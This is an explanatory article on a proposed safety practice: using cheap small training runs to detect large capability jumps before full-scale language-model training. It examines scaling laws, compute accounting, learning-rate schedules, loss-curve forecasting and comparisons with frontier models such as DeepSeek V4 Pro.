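# Using small training runs to detect capability jumps before full-scale AI training

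## The proposal and the terms it uses

Using small training runs to detect capability jumps is a proposed safety practice for developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Under the proposal, a developer with a better dataset or algorithm first uses it to train a model with a tiny fraction of the computation of a full-size training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then tests the small model and goes no further if it is far better than expected.

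Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, put the idea forward on 4 August of that year on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read. He named a figure: pause at, say, 10^19 floating-point operations, far less than the leading models of the time had used. If the model is already much better than the previous best AI at that point, then "kinky" jumps in capabilities lie ahead, by which he meant discontinuous ones, and the developer could stop the training. (The same short post proposes rules on how often to test, when to stop automatically and how much compute nobody should exceed.)

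He wanted two things measured during the pause: the model's error in predicting text, which is easy to measure, and its "real capabilities", which take more work. For the second, he listed benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam-like questions on 57 subjects, and tests for dangerous abilities such as deception, hacking, and surviving and spreading in the wild. He wrote that some developers already tracked prediction error during training, but few seemed to test for real capabilities.

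### Why Hillebrandt wanted a small run first

Hillebrandt starts from a common division of AI progress into three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. A developer can calculate compute exactly in advance, but nobody can predict as precisely how much a new algorithm or a cleaner dataset will help. By his figures, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months and the data needed every two years, but the effect of a single change can be much larger or smaller.

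Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a new method made each unit of compute as effective as a hundred units under the old method, a developer who used it in a frontier-size run would skip almost three years of that growth in one step. A developer who did not yet know the size of the gain could first try the method with only 10^19 operations. The resulting model would be on a par with one trained with 10^21 operations under the old method, which is still a tiny amount by current standards.

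History gives good reason to worry about the unknown factor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, an improvement that tracking compute alone would not have predicted. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4%.

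Pretraining on more data can also fail to produce a markedly better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had.

One part of Hillebrandt's reasoning needs a qualification, because only the developer paying for the compute knows exactly how much was used. Where a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Secrecy about the other two inputs, data and algorithms, was part of Hillebrandt's motive. He expected public high-quality text to run out by 2024, and large companies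 to turn to private data while guarding their algorithms. The test therefore has to run inside the company or with its cooperation. In a draft posted for comments, he suggested building the check into the training servers, with cryptography so that researchers need not worry about their intellectual property.

AI companies already do much of the necessary experimentation. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, called such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute for experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as for final training runs. Companies treat a large gain in these experiments as a reason to go ahead, and Hillebrandt's new suggestion is that they halt if the gain is very large.

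### The vocabulary of a training run

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, as opposed to FLOP per second, which describes the speed of a chip. Two quantities largely determine the total: the number of parameters N, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens D, the words and word fragments of the training text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, gives the usual accounting. Each parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes its prediction, and about twice that when the training algorithm works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. Hence the rule

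$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is training compute. The rule omits a cost that grows with the length of the passages the model reads. By the fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench*, that cost adds about a third to each layer of a small model (1,024 numbers wide, reading 2,048 tokens at a time) but only about 2% at Gopher's width of 16,384. An error of a third hardly matters next to the distance between a small run and the frontier. It can matter when two designs compete at the same small budget.

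The *recipe* is everything that defines a training run except its size: the data, the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the schedule and the settings. Hillebrandt's "better algorithms and data" are changes to the recipe.

Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Post-training* is everything after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for achieving certain goals. Post-training has grown, and Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

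*Loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Models that cut text into different tokens need a common unit, and researchers then use bits per byte. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates loss, or another score, to compute, parameters or data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this one to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

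E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the last term is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The constants come from one training recipe, so changing the data or the architecture means fitting them again, which takes more training runs.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives an older, simpler law in which loss falls as a power of compute. The exponent was about 0.05, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). With that exponent, loss falls slowly and steadily, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

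A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. A *small run* is the full training of a separate, smaller model with little compute. Hillebrandt wrote about pausing the training, which taken literally would produce a checkpoint, but he also wrote about using much less compute first, which fits a small run at least as well.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold for parameters or compute, because the boundary moves with technical progress and with a system's tools and permissions. The "previous frontier AI" in Hillebrandt's rule therefore refers to different models over time. It has also normally been through post-training, unlike a model paused early in pretraining.

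### How large a 10^19 FLOP run is

A budget in FLOP does not settle what model to train, because the developer still has to divide it between parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as approximately 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N in the compute rule gives

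$$6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2 = 10^{19}$$

and so N is about 290 million parameters and D about 5.8 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' own projections include a slightly larger neighbour, with 400 million parameters, 8.0 billion tokens and 1.92 × 10^19 FLOP. The smallest budget in one of their main experiments was 6 × 10^18 FLOP, so a 10^19 run sits near the bottom of the range that they used to fit their laws.

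The ratio of 20 is a convention, and developers often deliberately exceed it because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, by the same survey's count. At that ratio, 10^19 FLOP gives a model of only 30 million parameters trained on 56 billion tokens. A rule that specifies only a FLOP figure lets the developer choose either this model or the very different one that a ratio of 20 gives.

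The cost is trivial either way. If one modern GPU, the type of chip that does the arithmetic in AI training, delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Public figures for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training a small chatbot, suggest that this assumed speed is slightly cautious. The nanochat documentation on Mintlify lists 4 × 10^19 FLOP for its standard model, and the project's Mintlify leaderboard lists a baseline run of 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which works out at about 4.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU. The leaderboard page uses a price of about $3 per GPU-hour, while Epoch AI uses $1.90 to $2.20. At these prices, seven hours costs between $13 and $21.

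That money buys a weak model. The nanochat documentation likens its standard model, which uses four times the compute, to a kindergartener. The standard model can write stories, answer questions and hold a simple dialogue, at about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The software developer Willison (2025) described a conversation with an early nanochat model as "almost coherent". He also reported in October 2025 that a model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs would slightly outperform GPT-2. The baseline of late January 2026 needed about three hours to pass GPT-2's benchmark score. This fourfold speed-up in under four months shows how quickly training at this scale can improve, even if part of the gain came from faster software.

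The table sets the small run beside larger ones.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of 10^19 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small run, 290 million parameters | 10^19 | 1 | 20 tokens per parameter |
| nanochat, GPT-2 level | 4 × 10^19 | 4 | Mintlify |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10^23 | 59,000 | 6ND, with the sizes in Hoffmann and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 million | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time |
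| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 million | Epoch AI |

Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, which estimates that it cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours. Both estimates rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls often vague, and Epoch AI marks its GPT-4 figure as low-precision. Even if the GPT-4 figure were off by a factor of five, GPT-4 would still have used hundreds of thousands of times as much compute as the small run. Epoch AI calculates that if every person on Earth did one calculation per second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. At that rate, the 10^19 run would take about 40 years.

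### Four premises

Hillebrandt moves from a good result in a small model to a decision about a large one in a single step. That step contains four premises:

1. It is possible to compare a small run fairly with the frontier.
2. An advantage that shows up in the small run persists at full scale.
3. The small run's loss or test scores say something about the final model's abilities.
4. The signal is reliable enough to act on.

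The sections that follow test these premises against research on pretraining. None of them is obviously true.

Hillebrandt's published post compares the paused model with the previous frontier AI, while his draft compares it with the previous frontier model "at an earlier stage" of its training. This choice can decide the outcome, because a new recipe could beat the old one by a wide margin at 10^19 FLOP and still produce a model far worse than GPT-4.

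As for persistence, extrapolation from small runs has misled the field before. The 2020 scaling laws rested largely on small models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this guidance and built very large models trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues used larger models and better-matched training schedules, and found that these models were far too big for their compute budgets. Their own fitted formula was also less accurate for runs below 10^21 FLOP than for bigger ones, and 10^19 FLOP is well below that level.

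Abilities are even harder to predict from small runs. Hillebrandt conceded that some appear late in training, that loss improves early while test scores lag, and that a model that ends up better may look worse at first. Post-training then changes the model again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) treats the link between pretraining and abilities as a range and examines how high post-trained models score on each task for a given pretraining budget. If a pretraining budget corresponds to a range of scores, a small run can at best help locate that range.

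Each small run costs about $20, so a developer can make the test more reliable by repeating it a hundred times, for about $2,000, and averaging out the effects of chance. However, repetition does not correct an error that every small run shares, such as one that arises when a recipe's advantage shrinks or grows as the model gets larger.

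## An early checkpoint of a large model and a finished small model

Hillebrandt's 10^19 FLOP could go into the start of the full-size run, which yields a checkpoint, or into a complete small run. The resulting models are very different, and with this much compute only the small one is worth testing.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro after 10^19 FLOP

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about V4 Pro, its large open-weight model, to work out what such an early checkpoint would be like. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them for any one token, because each layer contains 384 separate blocks ("experts") and sends each token to just six of them, plus one that all tokens share. Only the active parameters cost compute, so they are the N in the 6ND rule. Magic's *>10x More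 Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a company that trains coding models, gives a more exact count of 48.85 billion and a total of 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP for the run. When V4 Pro had used 10^19 FLOP, it had therefore trained on

$$\frac{10^{19}}{6 \times 48.85 \times 10^{9}} \approx 34 \text{ million tokens}$$

which is about one millionth of its data.

A model at this point is almost untrained. Training changes the parameters once per batch of text, and V4 Pro's full-size batch is 94.4 million tokens, so 34 million is little more than a third of one batch. DeepSeek started with smaller batches, so the model had already gone through some updates, but the first 2,000 updates were deliberately weakened, as the next part explains. Completing all 2,000 on 34 million tokens would have required batches averaging 17,000 tokens, or about four short passages each. If the tokens spread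 evenly over the experts, each expert had processed about 530,000 of them, the length of a few novels. A model can learn little more from that than which words are common and which tend to follow each other.

For the same money, the 290-million-parameter run from the previous section trains on 5.8 billion tokens, 170 times as many as the V4 Pro checkpoint's 34 million. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the checkpoint's limited size adds almost nothing to its predicted loss, while its lack of data adds an enormous amount. Any model of this size would do badly after so few tokens, however good its recipe.

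The checkpoint would also lack parts of the recipe. V4 uses sparse attention, in which the model draws on a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it. DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 Flash without sparse attention for the first trillion tokens, and V4 Pro for longer. A developer could not use the early checkpoint to test whether sparse attention causes a jump in capabilities, because the model would not be using it yet.

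An early checkpoint of a large model may not exist unless someone plans to save it. Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, kept a permanent checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. At its smallest batch size, 4.2 million tokens, the run passed 10^19 FLOP after about 50 steps and had used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by its first permanent checkpoint.

### Why an unfinished model scores worse than a finished one

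Even a much later checkpoint is at a disadvantage because of the learning rate, which determines how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's learning rate from zero to 2.0 × 10^-4 over the first 2,000 steps, which keeps the untrained model stable. It held the rate there for most of the run and lowered it to a tenth of that value near the end. Researchers call this pattern warmup-stable-decay.

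Loss falls much faster once the learning rate starts to decay. A tutorial in the appendix of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains this by picturing a river valley in which height represents loss. While the learning rate is high, the parameters move downstream but also bounce between the slopes, well above the water. When the rate drops, they bounce less and sink to the valley floor. Much of the improvement was made before the decay, but the bouncing kept it from showing in the loss.

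The Multi-Power Law, which *Puro-2B* (2026) uses to diagnose its training runs, separates the two effects. In simplified form it is

$$L(t) \approx L_0 + A\,S(t)^{-\alpha} + B\sum_{k \le t}\Delta q_k$$

where S(t) is the training progress accumulated up to step t, and Δq_k is the change in the learning rate at step k. While the rate is constant, the last term is zero. When the rate falls, the term becomes negative and lowers the loss further. (The full law lets each reduction take effect gradually.) A checkpoint from the stable phase lacks this last term, so its loss is higher than that of a model which completed its schedule on the same compute.

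Under the older cosine schedule, the learning rate falls throughout the run at a pace that depends on the planned length, so each intermediate checkpoint has gone through a different amount of decay. Researchers who ignore these differences get wrong scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this error by matching each run's schedule to its length.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule offers a remedy that takes little extra compute. Nothing in the stable phase depends on when the run will end, so the developer can copy a checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy over a short stretch of extra training, and test the result, while the original continues at the high rate. If the decay takes a tenth as many tokens as the checkpoint has already trained on, finishing a copy of V4 Pro at 10% of its run would take another 1% of the run. Using a copy is important because a drop in loss taken early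 is not available again later. In *Puro-2B*, a run whose effective learning rate decayed early had less room to improve at the end.

Branching does not fix the problem with the checkpoint at 10^19 FLOP, because the model is almost certainly still in warmup at that point and lowering the learning rate cannot make up for text it has never trained on.

Developers also save some of their best data for the end. DeepSeek added data on agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools, during *midtraining*, a stage late in pretraining when developers mix in more specialized text. Marin used a cleaner set of mathematical text while the learning rate of its 32-billion-parameter model decayed. According to the same tutorial, good data helps most during the decay if that is when loss falls fastest. In some early experiments with a cosine schedule, however, saving the target data for the end did worse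 than spreading it evenly. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found the largest gains from midtraining in fields far from ordinary web text, such as code and mathematics. A safety test would check for jumps in those fields too, and a checkpoint from before midtraining cannot show the gains.

### Forecasting the end of a run from its beginning

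A checkpoint could still be useful if the early part of a run predicted the rest. Researchers have tried several ways of making this prediction, and their results give a rough idea of how far into a run a checkpoint must be to be useful.

The most direct way is to fit a curve to the loss so far and extend it. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* does so for models from Marin's Delphi family during midtraining. It describes the loss at a fraction τ of the run as

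$$L(\tau) = F + A\,g(\tau;\theta), \qquad g(1;\theta) = 0$$

so that F is the predicted final loss. The analysis fits this to the part of the curve up to a chosen point and compares F with the loss the run actually reached. It scores each method by the average and the worst absolute error. It tries four shapes for g: logarithmic, exponential, power law, and one with a shoulder. The choice matters because two shapes can fit the same early points and level off at different heights. An exponential flattens soon, while a power law keeps falling for longer. The task is also much easier than Hillebrandt's, since a model in midtraining has already been through most of its pretraining, and the only target is its loss on mathematical text.

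Finished small models can show the shape of the rest of a large model's loss curve. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's loss throughout training by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of the run completed. The curves had roughly the same shape for models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, whose training compute differed by a factor of 1,000, but only if the models shared the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per parameter, and fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates.

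If the curves coincide, one finished small run is enough to predict a large model's final loss from an early checkpoint. Suppose the small model's loss at 30% of its training was 1.1 times its final loss. If a large model's loss is 2.2 at the same point, its final loss should be about 2.0. Bergsma and colleagues align a whole stretch of the curve rather than a single point. They used the method to choose between settings for weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large. After 30% of training with 1.7 billion parameters, and 10% with 3.3 billion, they could pick a setting practically as good as the best. Picking the run with the lowest loss at the time failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

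These results do not cover the start of a run. Bergsma and colleagues excluded the first 20% of training when they scored their predicted curves, because the loss is noisy around the warmup. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which first described the effect in smaller models, excluded the first billion tokens from one of its fits for a similar reason. A billion tokens is about 30 times as much text as V4 Pro had processed at 10^19 FLOP. It is also uncertain whether the method would work for V4 Pro at all, because V4 Pro has experts and a different optimizer, unlike the models that Bergsma and colleagues trained.

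Zhao, Li and colleagues tested forecasts on 682 real training runs from many sources in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026). The forecaster receives the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts the rest. On pretraining runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made errors 70% smaller than a forecast that repeats the last value. LC-PFN, a neural network that extends curves without information about the experiment, made errors 66% smaller than the same baseline.

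Across 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs, Zhao and colleagues also varied how much of each run the forecaster received. In the table, an error of 1 is the error from assuming that the loss stays where it was at 20%. The second column converts each share of a run into compute for a run as large as V4 Pro's.

| Share of run | FLOP at V4 Pro's size | Repeat last value | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
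|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (settings only) | 0 | – | – | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 2% | 1.9 × 10^23 | 5.99 | – | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.80 | 2.13 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9.7 × 10^23 | 1.77 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 4.8 × 10^24 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The first 2% of the curve gives only modestly better predictions than the settings alone. By 10%, the two language models have most of the accuracy they reach at 20%. I would not apply these percentages too literally to V4 Pro, because 1% of its run is 330 billion tokens, more than many complete runs get. But 10^19 FLOP is almost 20,000 times less than even the table's 2% would be for V4 Pro.

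Early curves also don't reflect changes that come later. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models in which a code change and the length of the final decay took effect only after the first 20% of training. Choosing whichever model was ahead at 20% picked the eventual winner 46% of the time for the code change and 45% for the decay, no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got all 36 code-change pairs right, which they could do because they were given a description of the change.

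Runs that depart from the usual pattern are harder still to predict. Zhao and colleagues tested monitors on 100 runs that eventually failed, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Except for a rule based on the measure used to define many of the failures, no monitor caught half of them in advance. A sudden gain in capabilities is a different kind of departure, but there is little reason to expect curve forecasts to predict it any better.

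All these methods predict loss or reward. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) instead predict abilities in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*. They train a probe, a small additional network that uses a checkpoint's internal activity as it processes a question to estimate how likely the checkpoint is to answer correctly. For a checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 across six benchmarks, so it ranked a question the model could answer above one it could not about 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and an estimate based on loss reached only 58%. The probe also cut evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes.

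Liu, Lun and colleagues report that a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint also works on later ones. The later checkpoint has to exist before the probe can assess it, so the probe doesn't forecast the final model. The probe learns from the checkpoint's right and wrong answers, and an almost untrained model gives hardly any right ones. Testing a large run often with probes therefore takes little compute, but is only possible once the model gets enough answers right to train them.

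### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Frequent testing matters because some abilities come and go during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues) followed OLMo 3 and Apertus, another open model family, through pretraining. One test gives the model arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then a problem whose answer is 8. A model that just continues the pattern answers 4. OLMo 3 32B got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A developer who tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

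Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The swings also appeared when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. They propose that general and superficial solutions compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one the network uses. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

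The same models improved smoothly on ten ordinary datasets, so the swings do not make all testing unreliable. Wen and colleagues designed their own questions so that a tempting pattern conflicts with the right answer. But the differences between checkpoints can persist after further training. They fine-tuned a checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint did much better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After general post-training, it was also much more robust to attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

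A small run has the same problem, because its last checkpoint is also a single moment in training. In these experiments, smaller models switched to the general solution later and less steadily, or never did. Testing several late checkpoints of the small run would reveal some of this instability, but not an ability that appears only in larger models.

### Which model to test, and when

A test at 10^19 FLOP should use a finished small model. Its training should follow the whole recipe of the planned large run at a smaller scale, with the learning-rate decay and the late data in the same proportions. Ideally it should also use the same number of tokens per parameter, since this ratio changes the shape of the loss curve. V4 Pro trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with 50 million parameters on 34 billion tokens, compared with 290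 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20.

Developers already do something close to this. *Meta Models* (2026) describes Delphi as including 81 runs between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, all with one recipe. The project also publishes intermediate checkpoints, according to Marin's description of one of these models (*delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*), so outsiders can compare the two kinds of model directly. Magic trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute for each change it considers.

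Later, the developer can use checkpoints of the large run to check expectations based on the small runs. Bergsma and colleagues give an example with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Its loss curve showed a problem only after 90% of training, but comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the two had begun to diverge at about 60%. A numerical error in the code caused the problem. A large model whose loss fell unexpectedly far below the reference curve would deserve the same attention, although Bergsma and colleagues did not test whether the method detects jumps in capability.

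To test for dangerous abilities, the developer could copy the model at several nearby points in training, finish each copy with a short learning-rate decay and some of the data planned for the end of the run, and test them all. If the developer did this 10% of the way through a run like V4 Pro's, they could still stop the run and save most of the compute. But by then the run would have used 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's entire training, and the developer would already have a capable model.

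## Comparing a small run with the frontier

Hillebrandt would stop the training if, after 10^19 FLOP, the new AI is "already much better than the previous frontier AI". Taken literally, this calls for a *direct comparison*, in which the developer gives the small model and the frontier model the same tests. In a *same-compute comparison*, the developer trains a second small model on the old recipe, also with 10^19 FLOP, and compares the two small models. The second run costs only about $20.

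The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recipe. At this budget, only the same-compute comparison can detect a realistically sized gain.

### Why the direct comparison almost never gives a warning

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A small run that matched GPT-4 would therefore need a recipe more efficient than GPT-4's by a factor of

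$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{10^{19}} = 2{,}000{,}000$$

To match the frontier, the small run would need a roughly two-million-fold gain in compute efficiency in one step, far more than any gain in the history of language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from evaluations of more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times, roughly a ninetieth of what the small run would need. A two-million-fold gain would take 14 years at the same rate, and the frontier would also advance in that time.

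Even the 22,000-fold gain is a generous estimate for small models. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation, and no gain in their data reached 10,000-fold. They add that their work gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales, because some of the biggest improvements help large models more.

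Small runs do overtake frontier models eventually. The nanochat runs described earlier pass GPT-2, but that model dates from 2019.

Suppose a developer finds a recipe with an extraordinary gain of 1,000. The small run performs like an old-recipe model trained with 10^22 FLOP, one 2,000th of GPT-4's training compute. It is far worse than GPT-4, so the direct comparison gives no reason to stop. If the gain holds at full size, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would match an old-recipe model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI associates runs of that size with the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centres that companies were discussing for 2030.

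Even if a direct comparison gave a warning at 10^19 FLOP, the warning would come late. By then, anyone with the recipe could train a model as good as GPT-4 for about $20, so cancelling the large run would remove only part of the danger.

The direct comparison is also hard to do fairly. Frontier models have normally been through post-training, while the small model is a *base model*, which has only been through pretraining. Magic notes that base models are so sensitive to prompt wording that tests based on their answers are unreliable, so it measures loss instead. But measuring a frontier model's loss requires access to its base model, which the developers of Claude, Gemini and the GPT models keep private. In a same-compute comparison, the developer has both base models and can measure the loss of each.

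### Compute-equivalent gain

A same-compute comparison gives a difference in loss, but it is hard to tell from that alone whether a loss 6% lower, for example, is a minor or a major improvement. Researchers therefore convert the difference into compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a new recipe reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance, so a recipe that needs half as much has a gain of 2.

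Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute, because it need not be the same at every scale. If the old recipe reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C):

$$L_{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = L_{\text{old}}(C)$$

On a plot of loss against compute, each recipe has a falling curve. The same-compute comparison measures the vertical distance between the curves, and the gain is the horizontal distance.

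Here is an invented example in which the old recipe's loss falls by 10% for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.111 | 1.043 |
| 2.5 × 10^18 | 1.065 | 1.000 |
| 10^19 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| 4 × 10^19 | 0.939 | 0.881 |

With 10^19 FLOP, the old recipe reaches a loss of 1.000. The new recipe reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP, so f(10^19) = 4. At equal compute, this fourfold gain lowers the loss by 6%. A hundredfold gain would lower it by 19%, and the two-millionfold gain needed to match GPT-4 would nearly halve it.

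Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, so a 1% error in one of the losses in this example changes the estimated gain by about a quarter. The developer also needs more than one run of at least one recipe. A single run of each at 10^19 FLOP gives the difference in loss at that compute, but estimating the difference in compute at equal loss requires part of at least one recipe's curve of loss against compute.

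The direct comparison is a blunt test because, by this definition, a small run with compute c matches a frontier model trained with compute C only if the gain f(C) is at least C/c. The developer's choice of budget therefore determines how large a gain must be to count as a warning, and the test misses smaller gains even if they are dangerous.

A developer who has made many changes should measure them together. Gundlach and colleagues tested several changes one at a time and multiplied the gains, which predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain over an LSTM, the type of network that preceded today's transformers. When they tested all the changes together, they measured a 7.9-fold gain.

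### Magic's four runs

On 8 September 2026, Magic reported that its newest recipe, V5, matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. Everything about V5 here is the company's own claim. Magic trained four models of increasing size and measured their loss in bits per byte on private code from its own codebase and from codebases acquired from other startups. The last column shows how many times more compute V4 Pro used than each run, which is also the efficiency gain that run would have needed to match V4 Pro.

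| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Bits per byte on private code | V4 Pro's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| V5, first run | about 10^21 | 0.246 | about 9,700 |
| V5, second run | 1.12 × 10^22 | 0.222 | 860 |
| V5, third run | 1.58 × 10^23 | 0.202 | 61 |
| V5, fourth run | 1.63 × 10^24 | 0.194 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 | 0.202 | 1 |

The first two models were clearly worse than V4 Pro, so a direct comparison at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP would not have revealed a large gain. The third model matched V4 Pro and the fourth was better. Magic's claim of a 48-fold gain on this test comes from a curve fitted to its runs, which reaches V4 Pro's loss at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing V4 Pro's compute by the third run's would give 61. Magic puts the cost of the third run at about $0.5 million and the fourth at about $4 million. It estimates that a model as good as the fourth would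 cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

Magic did not have to train anything with DeepSeek's recipe, because a curve for the new recipe and one finished model from the old one are enough to estimate the gain at that model's compute. This is a practical alternative to a strict same-compute comparison if the old model's weights are public.

Magic's two smallest runs would have clearly shown that its recipe was unusually good, but they would have overstated the gain. A straight line through them on logarithmic axes reaches a loss of 0.202 at roughly 10^23 FLOP, which would put the gain at around 90 or 100, about twice the final estimate. The line is too optimistic because the curve flattens. Each run used 10 to 14 times the compute of the one before, and the loss fell by 10%, then 9%, then only 4%. A better forecast needs an estimate of the lowest loss the curve can reach, and that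 estimate is uncertain. In fits for several architectures, *Complex KDA* (2026) found that borrowing a lower minimum from another study slightly shifted the other fitted parameters. Hillebrandt's 10^19 FLOP is a hundredth of the compute in Magic's first run.

For everyday decisions, Magic uses the same idea on a smaller scale. It trains three models for each change to the recipe, fits a curve to them, and keeps the change if the curve suggests that it will help at full scale. It can keep a change that does slightly worse at the lowest budget if the curve falls faster. It rejects changes that help only the smallest model, and says it found many of these when it tried ideas on tiny models. Every few weeks, it also trained a model with a tenth of the compute of its largest runs.

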